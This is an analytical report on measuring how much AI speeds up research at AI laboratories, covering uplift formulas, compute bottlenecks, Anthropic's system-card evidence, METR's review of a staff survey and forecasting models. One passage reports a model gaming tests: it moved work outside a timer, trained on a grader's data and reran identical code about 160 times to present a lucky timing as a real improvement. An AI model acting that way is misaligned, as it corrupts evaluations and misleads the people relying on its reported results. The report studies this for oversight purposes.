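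If the researcher divides her time to get the most output, Cunningham's formula for task substitution gives her uplift, $U$, but the answer depends heavily on $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution between coding and other research work. If coding took half her time and becomes eight times as fast, her uplift is 1.8 when $\sigma$ is 0 and 4.5 when it is 2. Nobody has measured $\sigma$, so we can't infer much about her total output from the coding speed-up.

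### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to. Its descriptions of the comparison period vary, but output per person was flat from 2021 to 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

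In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, the METR researcher who led the original work on time horizons, tried to work out what this implies for researcher uplift. He assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI doesn't speed up anything else, and that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. The Cobb-Douglas function then gives

$$U = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.83$$

He also tried other elasticities, and the answer hardly changed. The last column of this table uses Cunningham's formula to show what one would conclude from knowing only that coding was eight times as fast.

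| Elasticity | Coding speed-up implied by 8× code | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift if code output rose 8× | Uplift if coding speed rose 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 | 4.50 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 | 5.70 |

Output is more informative than speed because it already reflects how researchers chose to spend their time. If code and other work are complements, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster. They would then produce eight times as much code only if coding had become more than eight times as fast, which would also free up a lot of time for other work. If the two are substitutes, researchers spend more time coding, so a much smaller speed-up is enough to explain the same amount of code. These differences nearly cancel, so the same increase in code implies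 a similar overall gain in research pace in both cases.

The eightfold figure also suggests that Amdahl's law describes this work poorly. If every project needed a fixed amount of code, a researcher who could finish at most twice as many projects would write at most twice as much code. Kwa thinks it reasonable that coding is less than 23 times as fast and still takes more than 17% of people's time, which would put the elasticity at 0.5 or above.

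However, the cancellation is partly luck. For small departures from an elasticity of 1, the change in the estimate is roughly

$$\Delta \ln U \approx s(1-s)\left[-\ln M + \tfrac{1}{2}(\ln M)^2\right](\sigma - 1)$$

where $M$ is the rise in code output. The bracket is zero when $M$ is $e^2$, or about 7.4, which happens to be close to 8. If code output rose 30-fold, the implied uplift would be 3.5 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 8.5 at an elasticity of 2. Anthropic's output per person has been climbing fast, from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then 8, so the same method could soon become much less precise.

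The estimate is also far more sensitive to the share of time spent coding than to the elasticity. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable, and he says a fuller analysis should vary it. The uplift is exactly 2 if the share is one third and 4.3 if it is 70%.

### How the true figure could be below 2

If coding took half of researchers' time, the uplift can be below 2 only if useful code has grown less than fourfold. In that case, the count of merged lines would overstate the growth in useful code by more than a factor of two.

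AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's first randomised trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and their finished changes were about 1.83 times as long when they could use it (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). If AI lengthens Anthropic's code by the same factor, adjusting for this reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. Pull requests grew by a similar factor at the company that set out to double its output.

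Kwa doubts that verbosity explains much more than a factor of two. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and he has the impression that the newest models aren't much wordier than earlier ones. Most of the later rise should therefore be additional code. This is plausible, but if researchers no longer have time to read the code agents write, they wouldn't notice if it had become wordier.

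Some of the extra code may also come from low-value Cadillac tasks. Kwa's examples from METR include making a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. The CES formula already assumes that extra code becomes less valuable as people write more of it, so the estimate would fall further only if an unusually large amount of the code were nearly useless, such as code written for fun.

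AI probably also speeds up routine code more than code where mistakes have serious consequences. When Kwa modelled this by giving high-stakes code a much smaller speed-up, the uplift fell to between 2.33 and 2.66. Also correcting for verbosity lowers it to between 1.84 and 2.08. But all of these figures assume that AI doesn't help outside coding. If it makes the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, the original uplift of 2.83 rises to 3.22.

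Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5, which he presents as his opinion. Colleagues at METR disagree with him. Nate Rush finds a twofold uplift plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one metric. Rush notes that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and roughly half of it has very little value, useful code has grown only about 2.5-fold, which would mean an uplift of about 1.6. He is also less sure than Kwa about whom the average covers. Anthropic counts everyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months, so the average could rise if occasional contributors stopped coding.

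The disagreement is therefore between roughly 1.6 and 2.8. Anthropic could narrow it by measuring how much time its researchers now spend coding and by having people rate samples of old and new code.

### Adding compute

A laboratory's progress also depends on its chips. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggests, in figures that Kwa quotes, that researchers and compute combine roughly like this:

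$$\text{pace of progress} = U^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

where $C$ is the factor by which compute has increased. With compute unchanged, a researcher uplift of 2.83 makes the laboratory 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the overall pace requires a researcher uplift of about 3.5. This is one reason Anthropic could say in April 2026 that AI had not come close to doubling its pace of progress, even if its researchers were more than twice as productive.

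Combining the two formulas gives an exponent of 0.275 (0.5 × 0.55) on code output. Each doubling of useful code would then raise the laboratory's pace by about 21%, and doubling the pace would take more than twelve times as much code.

The weights are a judgement, but they can be roughly checked against spending. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company minimises its costs, each input's weight equals its share of the research budget. They cite an estimate that salaries made up around a third of the cost of developing leading models. With a weight of one third on researchers, an uplift of 2.83 makes the laboratory only 1.41 times as fast, and doubling its pace requires an uplift of 8. The salary estimate dates from 2024 and includes the cost of final training runs, so it may understate researchers' weight in the work before those runs.

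Agents also compete with experiments for chips. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but it didn't give the share itself. If agents took a tenth of the chips that had been running experiments, the speed-up would fall from 1.77 to 1.69 under Greenblatt's weights.

Kwa warns that a modest speed-up from AI can coincide with a large rise in total research effort. If compute grew eightfold in two years and researcher uplift reached 3.5, the formula would give a 5.1-fold rise in effort, to which AI's help would contribute only a factor of 2. But more research effort doesn't translate directly into faster progress. Cunningham and colleagues assume, as a rough calibration, that research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both been tripling every year. On those figures, progress has stayed at a steady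 rate despite rapidly growing effort, because new ideas get harder to find. A single jump in researcher uplift would therefore speed up progress at first, but the gain would fade unless better models kept raising the uplift.

### Could compute cancel the gain?

Greenblatt's formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between researchers and compute, so more research labour always helps. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that the two are probably complements, because testing new ideas takes compute. They point out that, of the fields they compared, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress in software, each three- to fourfold a year. Researchers have also been automating their programming for decades, first with better libraries and then with AI, and this has not dramatically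 sped up science.

Erdil and Barnett borrow their figure of 0.7 from an estimate of the elasticity between labour and capital in US manufacturing. They admit that all of this evidence is weak and that AI research might be unusual. The growth rates in particular show that compute and progress rose together, which could happen whether or not compute limited progress.

The consequences depend heavily on how large the uplift is. This table applies the CES formula with Greenblatt's weights and a fixed amount of compute:

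| Elasticity between researchers and compute | Pace with researcher uplift of 2.83 | Pace with uplift of 10 | Pace with uplift of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 0.7 | 1.67 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 1.77 | 3.5 | 12.6 |
| 2.58 | 1.92 | 5.1 | 41 |

At today's uplift, it makes little difference whether the elasticity is 0.7 or 2.58. The difference becomes very large when AI does nearly all the research, which is the future most of the debate is about. For the present, the elasticity matters only if it is close to 0, because extra research labour then adds almost nothing without extra chips.

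Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company keeps its costs as low as it can, its mix of research compute ($K$) and researchers ($L$) depends on wages ($w$) and the price of compute ($r$):

$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

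The more a company shifts towards compute when compute gets cheaper, the larger $\sigma$ must be. Whitfill and Wu found a value of 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.

They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments close in size to the leading models. These models have grown so fast that such experiments have become more expensive relative to wages, even though each unit of compute has become cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, as one would expect if they couldn't do without the experiments. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

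The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and some wages come from job postings and websites. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed that it was always a third as large as training compute. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, even though it is one of the two inputs whose effect they wanted to estimate. Epoch AI later estimated that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The definitions may differ, and a constant error in the ratio wouldn't matter, but a ratio that changed over the decade could badly distort the result.

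The higher estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 when the sample starts in 2020, and to 0.89 with a different method of calculating the price of compute, which would make the inputs mild complements. In a later paper, Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the pair's findings inconclusive.

### Getting more from the same chips

Tom Davidson had already replied to Erdil and Barnett in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). An elasticity of about 0.7 implies that unlimited numbers of superhuman researchers could make progress only about six times as fast with today's chips, but Davidson finds any ceiling below tenfold implausible. Such researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early, test ideas on smaller models and make every part of the software more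 efficient. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of most of these options, so estimates from manufacturing may exaggerate the compute bottleneck. Those estimates also come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, so they provide very little evidence about a hundredfold change.

Davidson also argues that compute matters only because it allows experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments of the same quality on the same chips. It can't run more experiments near the size of its largest models if those models keep growing. But Davidson points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years, so the number of possible experiments near that size has fallen. Progress in algorithms didn't slow, as it should have if such experiments were essential.

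This is a good reason to doubt an elasticity of 0. It gives less reason to trust small experiments, because some improvements may show up only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that the efficiency of training algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. If so, a laboratory can't always tell from a small experiment how much an idea will improve its next big model.

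Davidson's best guess is an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1, which means compute would hardly slow progress until AI labour had grown by several orders of magnitude. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* held a similar view. They expected compute for experiments to be a bottleneck, but thought abundant AI labour could learn much more from each experiment. In the scenario they discussed, progress might be between 2 and 20 times as fast.

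In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to imagine a company with the same compute as a real laboratory but fewer researchers and much less time. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make far less progress should expect a company with more and faster researchers to make far more. They guess that a laboratory with 50 times the time, 50 times the staff and only world-class researchers would progress about 20 times as fast.

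Their argument works only if gains and losses are roughly symmetrical, and they aren't when research labour and compute are complements. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, cutting research labour to a tenth makes a laboratory 4.6 times slower, but increasing it tenfold makes the laboratory only 2.7 times faster. Someone can therefore consistently believe that slow researchers would be a disaster and that very fast ones would soon run short of chips.

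Nobody has tested these intuitions against a laboratory's real output. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate depends on shaky data and assumptions. Until somebody runs experiments, the most reasonable estimate for 2026 is an overall speed-up somewhat below the researcher uplift, and extrapolating to a hundredfold uplift is mostly guesswork.

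### What an engineering benchmark leaves out

Models can reach the maximum score on a benchmark suite that covers only engineering while the laboratory's pace barely changes. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the same program for training a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that these figures are not speed-ups in real training, because they depend on how inefficient the original program was.

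Even a real improvement of that size can have a limited effect. If two stages of training each use half the compute and AI eliminates almost all the compute needed for one of them, the whole process becomes only twice as efficient. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues expect AI progress to come in spurts, each ending when the part that AI can't improve becomes the bottleneck.

The same thing can happen with researchers' time. Suppose coding took half their time before AI and is now ten times as fast, and the elasticity between coding and other work is 0.5. With Greenblatt's weights, the laboratory moves 1.6 times as fast as it did without AI. Making coding another ten times faster raises this to 1.9, while doubling the speed of everything else instead raises it to 2.1. At an elasticity of 1, the faster coding helps more, giving 3.5 compared with 2.3 for doubling the speed of everything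 else. Whether an engineering benchmark is a good guide to the laboratory's pace therefore depends on the elasticity as well as on what the benchmark covers.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research tasks as complements and distinguishes two ways AI can improve. It can do more work per unit of compute, or it can take over tasks that only people could do before. Higher scores on a fixed suite of engineering tasks are evidence about those tasks, but they give little information about how many others still need a person. The model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments, so it can't be used to determine how fast a laboratory would go once AI could do every research task.

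Chan and colleagues divide AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Of the work that benchmarks mostly miss, choosing which experiments to run probably matters most for the pace of a laboratory, because it determines how much the laboratory learns from its scarce chips. If better choices doubled the number of useful results from the same compute, the laboratory would speed up as much as if its compute had doubled. With Greenblatt's weights, it would be 1.37 times as fast, about the same gain as from tripling its output of useful code.

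A survey cited by Davidson provides a little direct evidence that this kind of skill is valuable. Eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, and the best researchers are presumably better at engineering too. But compute would be the same in both cases, so their answer is some evidence against the view that only compute matters.

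Judging results comes a close second, because following up a false result wastes chips as well as the researcher's time. Anthropic says that people are still better at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. When agents produce experiments faster, researchers have to make these decisions more often. If they can't keep up, the laboratory will either leave results unread or use its compute on experiments that nobody has thought through.

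## What laboratories report about their own speed-up

Outsiders usually see only benchmark scores, but in the spring of 2026 Anthropic published a benchmark score together with a success rate, a staff poll and an estimate of its overall speed-up, all for roughly the same months. Its best model made a test program 52 times as fast, staff thought they were about four times as productive as they would be without AI, and the company estimated that AI had less than doubled its rate of progress.

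### Four figures from one company

The first three figures in this table come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The fourth comes from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is the account of a model's tests and risks that a company publishes alongside the model.

| Measure | Result | Who or what judged it | Main known bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a small training program | About 3× in May 2025, 52× in April 2026 | A timer and correctness checks | Depends on how slow the original program was |
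| Success on the most open-ended coding sessions | 76% in May 2026, up 50 points in six months | A Claude model | Shifts with the work that staff choose to hand over |
| Output compared with having no AI | About 4× (median) in March 2026 | 130 research staff, about themselves | People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them |
| Overall rate of AI progress | Below 2× in April 2026 | Anthropic | Outsiders can't check most of the evidence |

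The training-program test is the most objective of the four, but it is also the least direct measure of how fast a laboratory works. Anthropic sets the goal and the correctness checks in advance, and the model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Anthropic puts little weight on the speed-up multiple and more on how models compare with each other, or with a person, on the same program.

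Anthropic counts a session as successful if Claude clearly did what the user asked and needed no correction, so a mistake that the user overlooked can pass as a success. The success rate is higher than the 35% that OpenAI measured with a classifier for agents working alone on tasks of four to eight hours. The two rates aren't directly comparable, though, because Anthropic sorts sessions by how open-ended they are and OpenAI sorts them by length.

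In its poll, Anthropic asked staff to compare their output when using Mythos Preview with their output without any AI, "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". This is close to asking about old tasks, so Cadillac tasks shouldn't inflate the answers.

Staff may have found it hard to leave out work that nobody would have done otherwise. Anthropic gives an example from April, when Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. If the engineer spent a month on the fixes and counted the result as four years of output, that month would look 48 times as productive.

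Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold, partly because METR found that developers overestimate the help they get. If the staff overestimated by as much as the developers in METR's first trial, the true gain was about 2.7-fold. That is close to the 2.5-fold gain Kwa estimated from the growth in Anthropic's code, although both estimates depend on rough assumptions.

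The training-program score and the amount of code Anthropic's engineers merge have both risen, but not in a consistent ratio. Between May and late 2025, the score rose more than fivefold, while merged code per person rose 2.5-fold at most. Between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, both roughly tripled, with the score rising from 16.5× to 52×. More merged code also doesn't necessarily mean faster research.

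### When every model passes

Anthropic originally used tests like this one only to rule out dramatic acceleration, and Wijk and colleagues reasoned similarly from RE-Bench. Once models pass nearly every task, the suite provides no evidence that they are still below the threshold.

Mythos Preview had reached that point by April 2026. The table shows some of the tasks that still had room for higher scores. The last column gives Anthropic's estimate of how long a person would need to do as well.

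| Task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a low-level chip program | 252× | 190× | 399× | 200× in 8 hours, 300× in 40 hours |
| Speeding up a small training program | 16.5× | 34× | 52× | More than 4× in 4–8 hours |
| Forecasting a time series (prediction error) | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 | Below 5.3 in 40 hours |
| Writing a compiler (complex tests passed) | 69% | 66% | 77% | 90% in 40 hours |

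The multiples can be misleading because each further gain takes much more work, so the ratio between two scores isn't the ratio of research effort. On the chip program, a person reaches 200× in one day but needs four more days to reach 300×.

Agent software can also affect scores more than the choice of model. Opus 4.6 scored lower than its predecessor on the chip program when both used the standard agent software. With experimental software, it reached 427×, which was higher than the later Mythos Preview scored with the standard software. A laboratory could raise its scores by improving its agent software without training a new model, and its research may or may not benefit to the same extent.

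Mythos Preview also found new ways to cheat. On the training program, it moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timed section, so the timer measured little more than a lookup. On the forecasting task, it found the grader's data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded the attempts that its checks flagged, and people reviewed the best-scoring attempts by hand.

The same habit appeared in a case from daily work, with no grader involved. A user asked the model to make a program faster. After finishing its optimisations, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code, and recorded an unusually lucky timing as a new best. Anyone looking only at the best time would have credited the model with an improvement that didn't exist.

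Anthropic therefore based its April decision mainly on how the model performed in everyday work at the company. Its Responsible Scaling Officer talked to employees, watched how research was going and concluded that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. Anthropic admits that it is hard to show others the basis for this judgement, because the model does so well on any task that is clear enough to serve as a test.

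Outside testers partly supported that judgement. They gave an early version of the model an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five main insights, while Opus 4.6 found two. An experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to find and test those four. The model missed the fifth partly because it judged its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions, though it was also short of time. The testers noted that the problem was well defined and quick to check, so it may be unusually easy to automate.

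### METR's objections to the staff survey

Anthropic had already moved away from tests in February. In its *Risk Report* (2026), the company rated the risk from automated research as "very low" because it thought Opus 4.6 was far from able to fully automate the work. It also said it hoped to develop new model assessments as the current ones saturated.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools.

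The survey's answer options were a serious weakness. The lowest probability employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as less than 50%. If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen this option, and the survey would have looked unanimous. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people give any percentage.

METR also doubted that the employees could judge this well, because the developers in its own trial had been so wrong about AI's effect on their work. It was especially sceptical that people could predict how much a model they had barely used would improve with better tools.

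Even perfectly accurate answers to the survey would not have ruled out a large speed-up, because the questions were about replacing researchers, and AI could greatly speed up research before it can do that. METR gives the example of AI that writes the code, runs the experiments and analyses the results while people choose the direction. The same objection applies to any argument that a speed-up must be small because the model still lacks some of the researchers' skills.

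METR considered the other problems with the survey's design minor. The sample was small, at 16 employees. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening line that it would help decide whether the model had reached the company's AI Safety Level 4 for research, and the key question asked about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". Five employees at first gave a more worrying answer than "unlikely", and Anthropic messaged them to clarify what they meant, but did not message those whose answers were reassuring. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, though it had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

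Anthropic reported that none of the five participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of them had never directly answered the question. METR counted this as a significant issue in its original review.

When METR published the review in May, it said it still agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on evidence from outside the report, including its own evaluations and the lack of any public reports of Opus 4.6 automating a major field of research. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. The February conclusion may well have been right, but readers couldn't have known that from the survey.

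METR expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted answer and updated the review on that assumption. In Anthropic's next survey, in April, one of 18 employees thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four more gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, but this time it didn't talk to them. METR had sent Anthropic its list of objections in late March, which may have influenced this small change.

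### Turning staff productivity into a laboratory's pace

The April system card also converts staff productivity into a rate of progress. Anthropic estimated that, because of limited compute and diminishing returns, doubling that rate would require a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed.

Anthropic didn't publish the calculation, but these statements are enough for a rough reconstruction. Suppose the pace of progress depends on researcher uplift, $U$, through a simple power:

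$$\text{pace} = U^{a}$$

If $U$ has to be about 40 for the pace to double, $a$ is $\ln 2 / \ln 40$, or about 0.19. This is much lower than Greenblatt's 0.55, and lower than the one third implied by the share of salaries in the cost of developing models. The choice makes a large difference:

| Researcher uplift | Pace if $a$ is 0.19 | Pace if $a$ is 0.33 | Pace if $a$ is 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
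| 4 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| 40 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 7.6 |

The fourfold gain that staff reported in April would already have put Anthropic slightly over the threshold with Greenblatt's weight, but it is far below the threshold with Anthropic's own weight. The company's conclusion therefore depended at least as much on the choice of weight as on anything it had measured about the model.

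METR's later assessment doesn't settle which weight is right, because the answer depends on how much AI raised staff productivity, which is uncertain. METR found a 1.9-fold acceleration in progress and guessed that AI caused 80% of it. If so, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The twelvefold productivity uplift that staff reported in October would then imply a weight of about 0.22, close to Anthropic's April value. But if staff greatly overestimated and the true uplift was 2.7-fold, the implied weight would be Greenblatt's 0.55.

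If uplift doubles again, the predicted pace rises by about 16% with a weight of 0.22 and by 46% with a weight of 0.55.

### An index that bends upwards

In the April card, Anthropic also introduced a measure that doesn't rely on staff opinions, a version of Epoch AI's capabilities index that includes Anthropic's internal tests. A statistical method places about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks on one scale, so that each model's capability can be estimated from whichever tests it has scores for. Anthropic then fits two straight lines to the scores of its leading models over time and divides the slope of the later line by the slope of the earlier one.

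The recent slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where Anthropic put the break between the lines. The estimate is imprecise because few models advanced the frontier and because most of the benchmarks in the index were too easy for Mythos Preview, the same saturation problem that affects individual tests.

Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled its pace. The conversion from productivity to progress was one. The others are harder for outsiders to assess:

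- It interviewed the people involved and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, done without significant help from the models available at the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence and the evidence it can least substantiate in public.
- The slope describes how fast Anthropic improved before Mythos Preview existed, so any help from AI came from earlier models. That is true, but it also means the slope can't show what Mythos Preview would do for its successors.
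- Early claims that the model had made major research contributions by itself shrank when Anthropic looked into them. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic concedes that it followed up only on the positive claims, so it would not have found contributions that people had underrated.

Anthropic argues that the index is still useful for ruling out acceleration, because steady progress would mean that AI isn't speeding it up. That doesn't quite follow. Steady progress has required rapidly growing effort, so AI could be contributing a great deal to a laboratory that would otherwise have slowed down.

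### From June to November

The June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 was more reassuring. Anthropic judged that the new model was well below its human engineers at AI research and in line with the expected trend of improvement. METR's test results were consistent with this.

In August, Anthropic said that AI made its internal research significantly faster, though not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quotes the company as writing "we are less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports". Anthropic explained that its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer showed improvements in its models.

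Anthropic meant the threshold to give early warning. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company as saying that its main worry is a feedback loop in which a year's progress equals a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in scale. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic regards a doubling as the point where self-improvement may start to become a problem. A company that wants to act early has to do so before the evidence of a doubling is conclusive.

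Anthropic built a new test, CoBench, from problems in its own work that its staff had already solved. The model has to find the root cause of each problem. Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably. It thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. thezvi reports scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased system called Model 2.

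These results show a larger change than the capability index does. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the index, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress, but it was 12.5 points above Mythos 5 on CoBench. Mythos 5 also did worse than the earlier Mythos Preview, which is odd because removing the problems that Mythos Preview could solve should have put it at a disadvantage.

One explanation, a guess by thezvi, is that Anthropic made Model 2 for internal work and trained it less on the general skills that most benchmarks cover. If it is right, CoBench is the better guide to how much Model 2 helps Anthropic's researchers, and public benchmarks would have missed most of the gain. But CoBench tests only the diagnosis of problems that people have already recognised and solved, not the separate skill of deciding which problems are worth attention.

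Anthropic did not rely on a benchmark result when it declared in November that it had met the threshold. The April formula does not explain the decision either, since the twelvefold productivity that staff reported in October gives a pace of only about 1.6. Anthropic had either changed its view of the formula or given more weight to other evidence.

### The share of research that Claude leads

In September, Anthropic introduced another measure, the R&D Automation Index, which rates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude carries out and how independently. The share of the work that Claude "leads", the fourth level on the index's scale, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervise the work at that level.

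The 26% figure measures delegation, and converting it to a speed-up requires further assumptions. Suppose it is a share of the work that researchers did before AI, that this work now takes none of their time, and that AI doesn't help with the rest. If every project needs the same mix of work, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35. Time spent supervising the AI would lower that factor, and AI help with the other 74% would raise it, possibly by much more.

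The gain could also be far smaller if much of the work that Claude leads would not otherwise have been done. Suppose researchers do everything they did before, in the same time, and also have Claude run extra experiments that make up 26% of the total. The index would still be 26%, but the laboratory would have gained only the value of those experiments.

Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. A model might rate Claude's contribution too highly, or miss work that leaves no written record, such as a conversation that changed the direction of a project. If those errors stayed the same from February to August, the increase would still be informative. But if Anthropic replaces the model that does the rating, that alone could change the index. Researchers could check the model's ratings by rating a sample of the same work themselves, without seeing those ratings.

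The figures from other laboratories are harder to compare with these. OpenAI and Google have released data on how often their agents complete research tasks, which measure how reliably work can be delegated to agents, not how fast the whole organisation works.

### Incentives in both directions

Anthropic has reasons to make AI's contribution look large. It sells Claude to people who want to get more done, and it argues that governments should prepare for AI that improves itself. The claim that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code helps it sell Claude and supports that argument.

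The company also has reasons to make the contribution look small when it assesses risk. It plans to complete ambitious security research, central logging of all critical AI development, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and stronger internal attempts to break its safeguards by the time its models reach the threshold. thezvi thinks that in August it was not close to finishing all of these. If so, it would have been awkward to declare then that the models had reached the threshold.

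Anthropic's emphasis fits both incentives. In *When AI builds itself*, it wrote that AI already makes it move much faster than before. In the April system card, where it had to apply the threshold, it stressed how little a productivity gain speeds up overall progress. The statements are compatible, since a laboratory that moves 1.3 or 1.6 times as fast is noticeably faster but still below a doubling.

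The small choices in measurement are more revealing than the tone. Following up only with employees who gave worrying answers, and investigating only claims that AI had made a major contribution, could lower the apparent risk but not raise it. However, Anthropic also reported that its models had cheated, that there were reasons to doubt its own poll, and that it was growing less certain. It would not want to publicize these things if it cared only about looking good.

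thezvi expects any leading laboratory to change a threshold, or find a way round it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. In November, Anthropic declared its threshold met instead. This carries more weight than its earlier denials because it was costly, though not as much as it would from a company with no interest in the idea that AI progress needs slowing down.

The laboratory can limit how much outside review helps. When METR reviewed the February report, Anthropic had the right to veto publication. It didn't use the veto or make any redactions, but METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. In October, METR had much more access, but Anthropic made extensive redactions. METR also recommends reporting figures that depend less on opinion, such as how efficient a laboratory's algorithms are from year to year and how much it spends on each input to research.

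## Models that turn scores into speed-up estimates

Forecasters extend a trend in benchmark scores to the level at which they think AI could do a particular job, assume how fast research would go at that level, and estimate the speed-up for the years in between. They can't fit a curve relating scores to speed-ups because almost nobody has measured both. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Eli Lifland and former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, has revised its models several times since 2025, and the revisions show which assumptions affect the result most.

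### From a score to a multiplier

The group's early models accompanied *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) tried to predict when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One of their methods extended the trend in METR's time horizons. For the other, they expected AI to match the best humans on five RE-Bench tasks in 2026, then added time for everything the benchmark leaves out.

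At the 2024 pace of progress, Lifland's median estimates for these gaps included 18 months for longer tasks, three for large codebases and six for working without ready-made feedback. Only the estimates for task length and for cost and speed had much data behind them. Two outside forecasters estimated about 18 months for the feedback gap, three times Lifland's figure.

AI would also speed up research before it became a superhuman coder, so the model needed a progress multiplier for the time between. If the multiplier is $m_0$ today and $m_1$ when the superhuman coder arrives, the intended value a fraction $x$ of the way there was

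$$m = 1 + (m_0 - 1)^{1-x}(m_1 - 1)^{x}$$

With $m_0$ at 1.1 and $m_1$ at 8.5, the halfway multiplier is 1.87. A bug in the code left out the subtraction of 1 and gave 3.06 instead. Lifland and Jurkovic later reported that the bug had moved the model's median date by about nine months. The correct formula is itself an assumption, since nobody had measured a halfway multiplier.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, uses a longer chain of steps:

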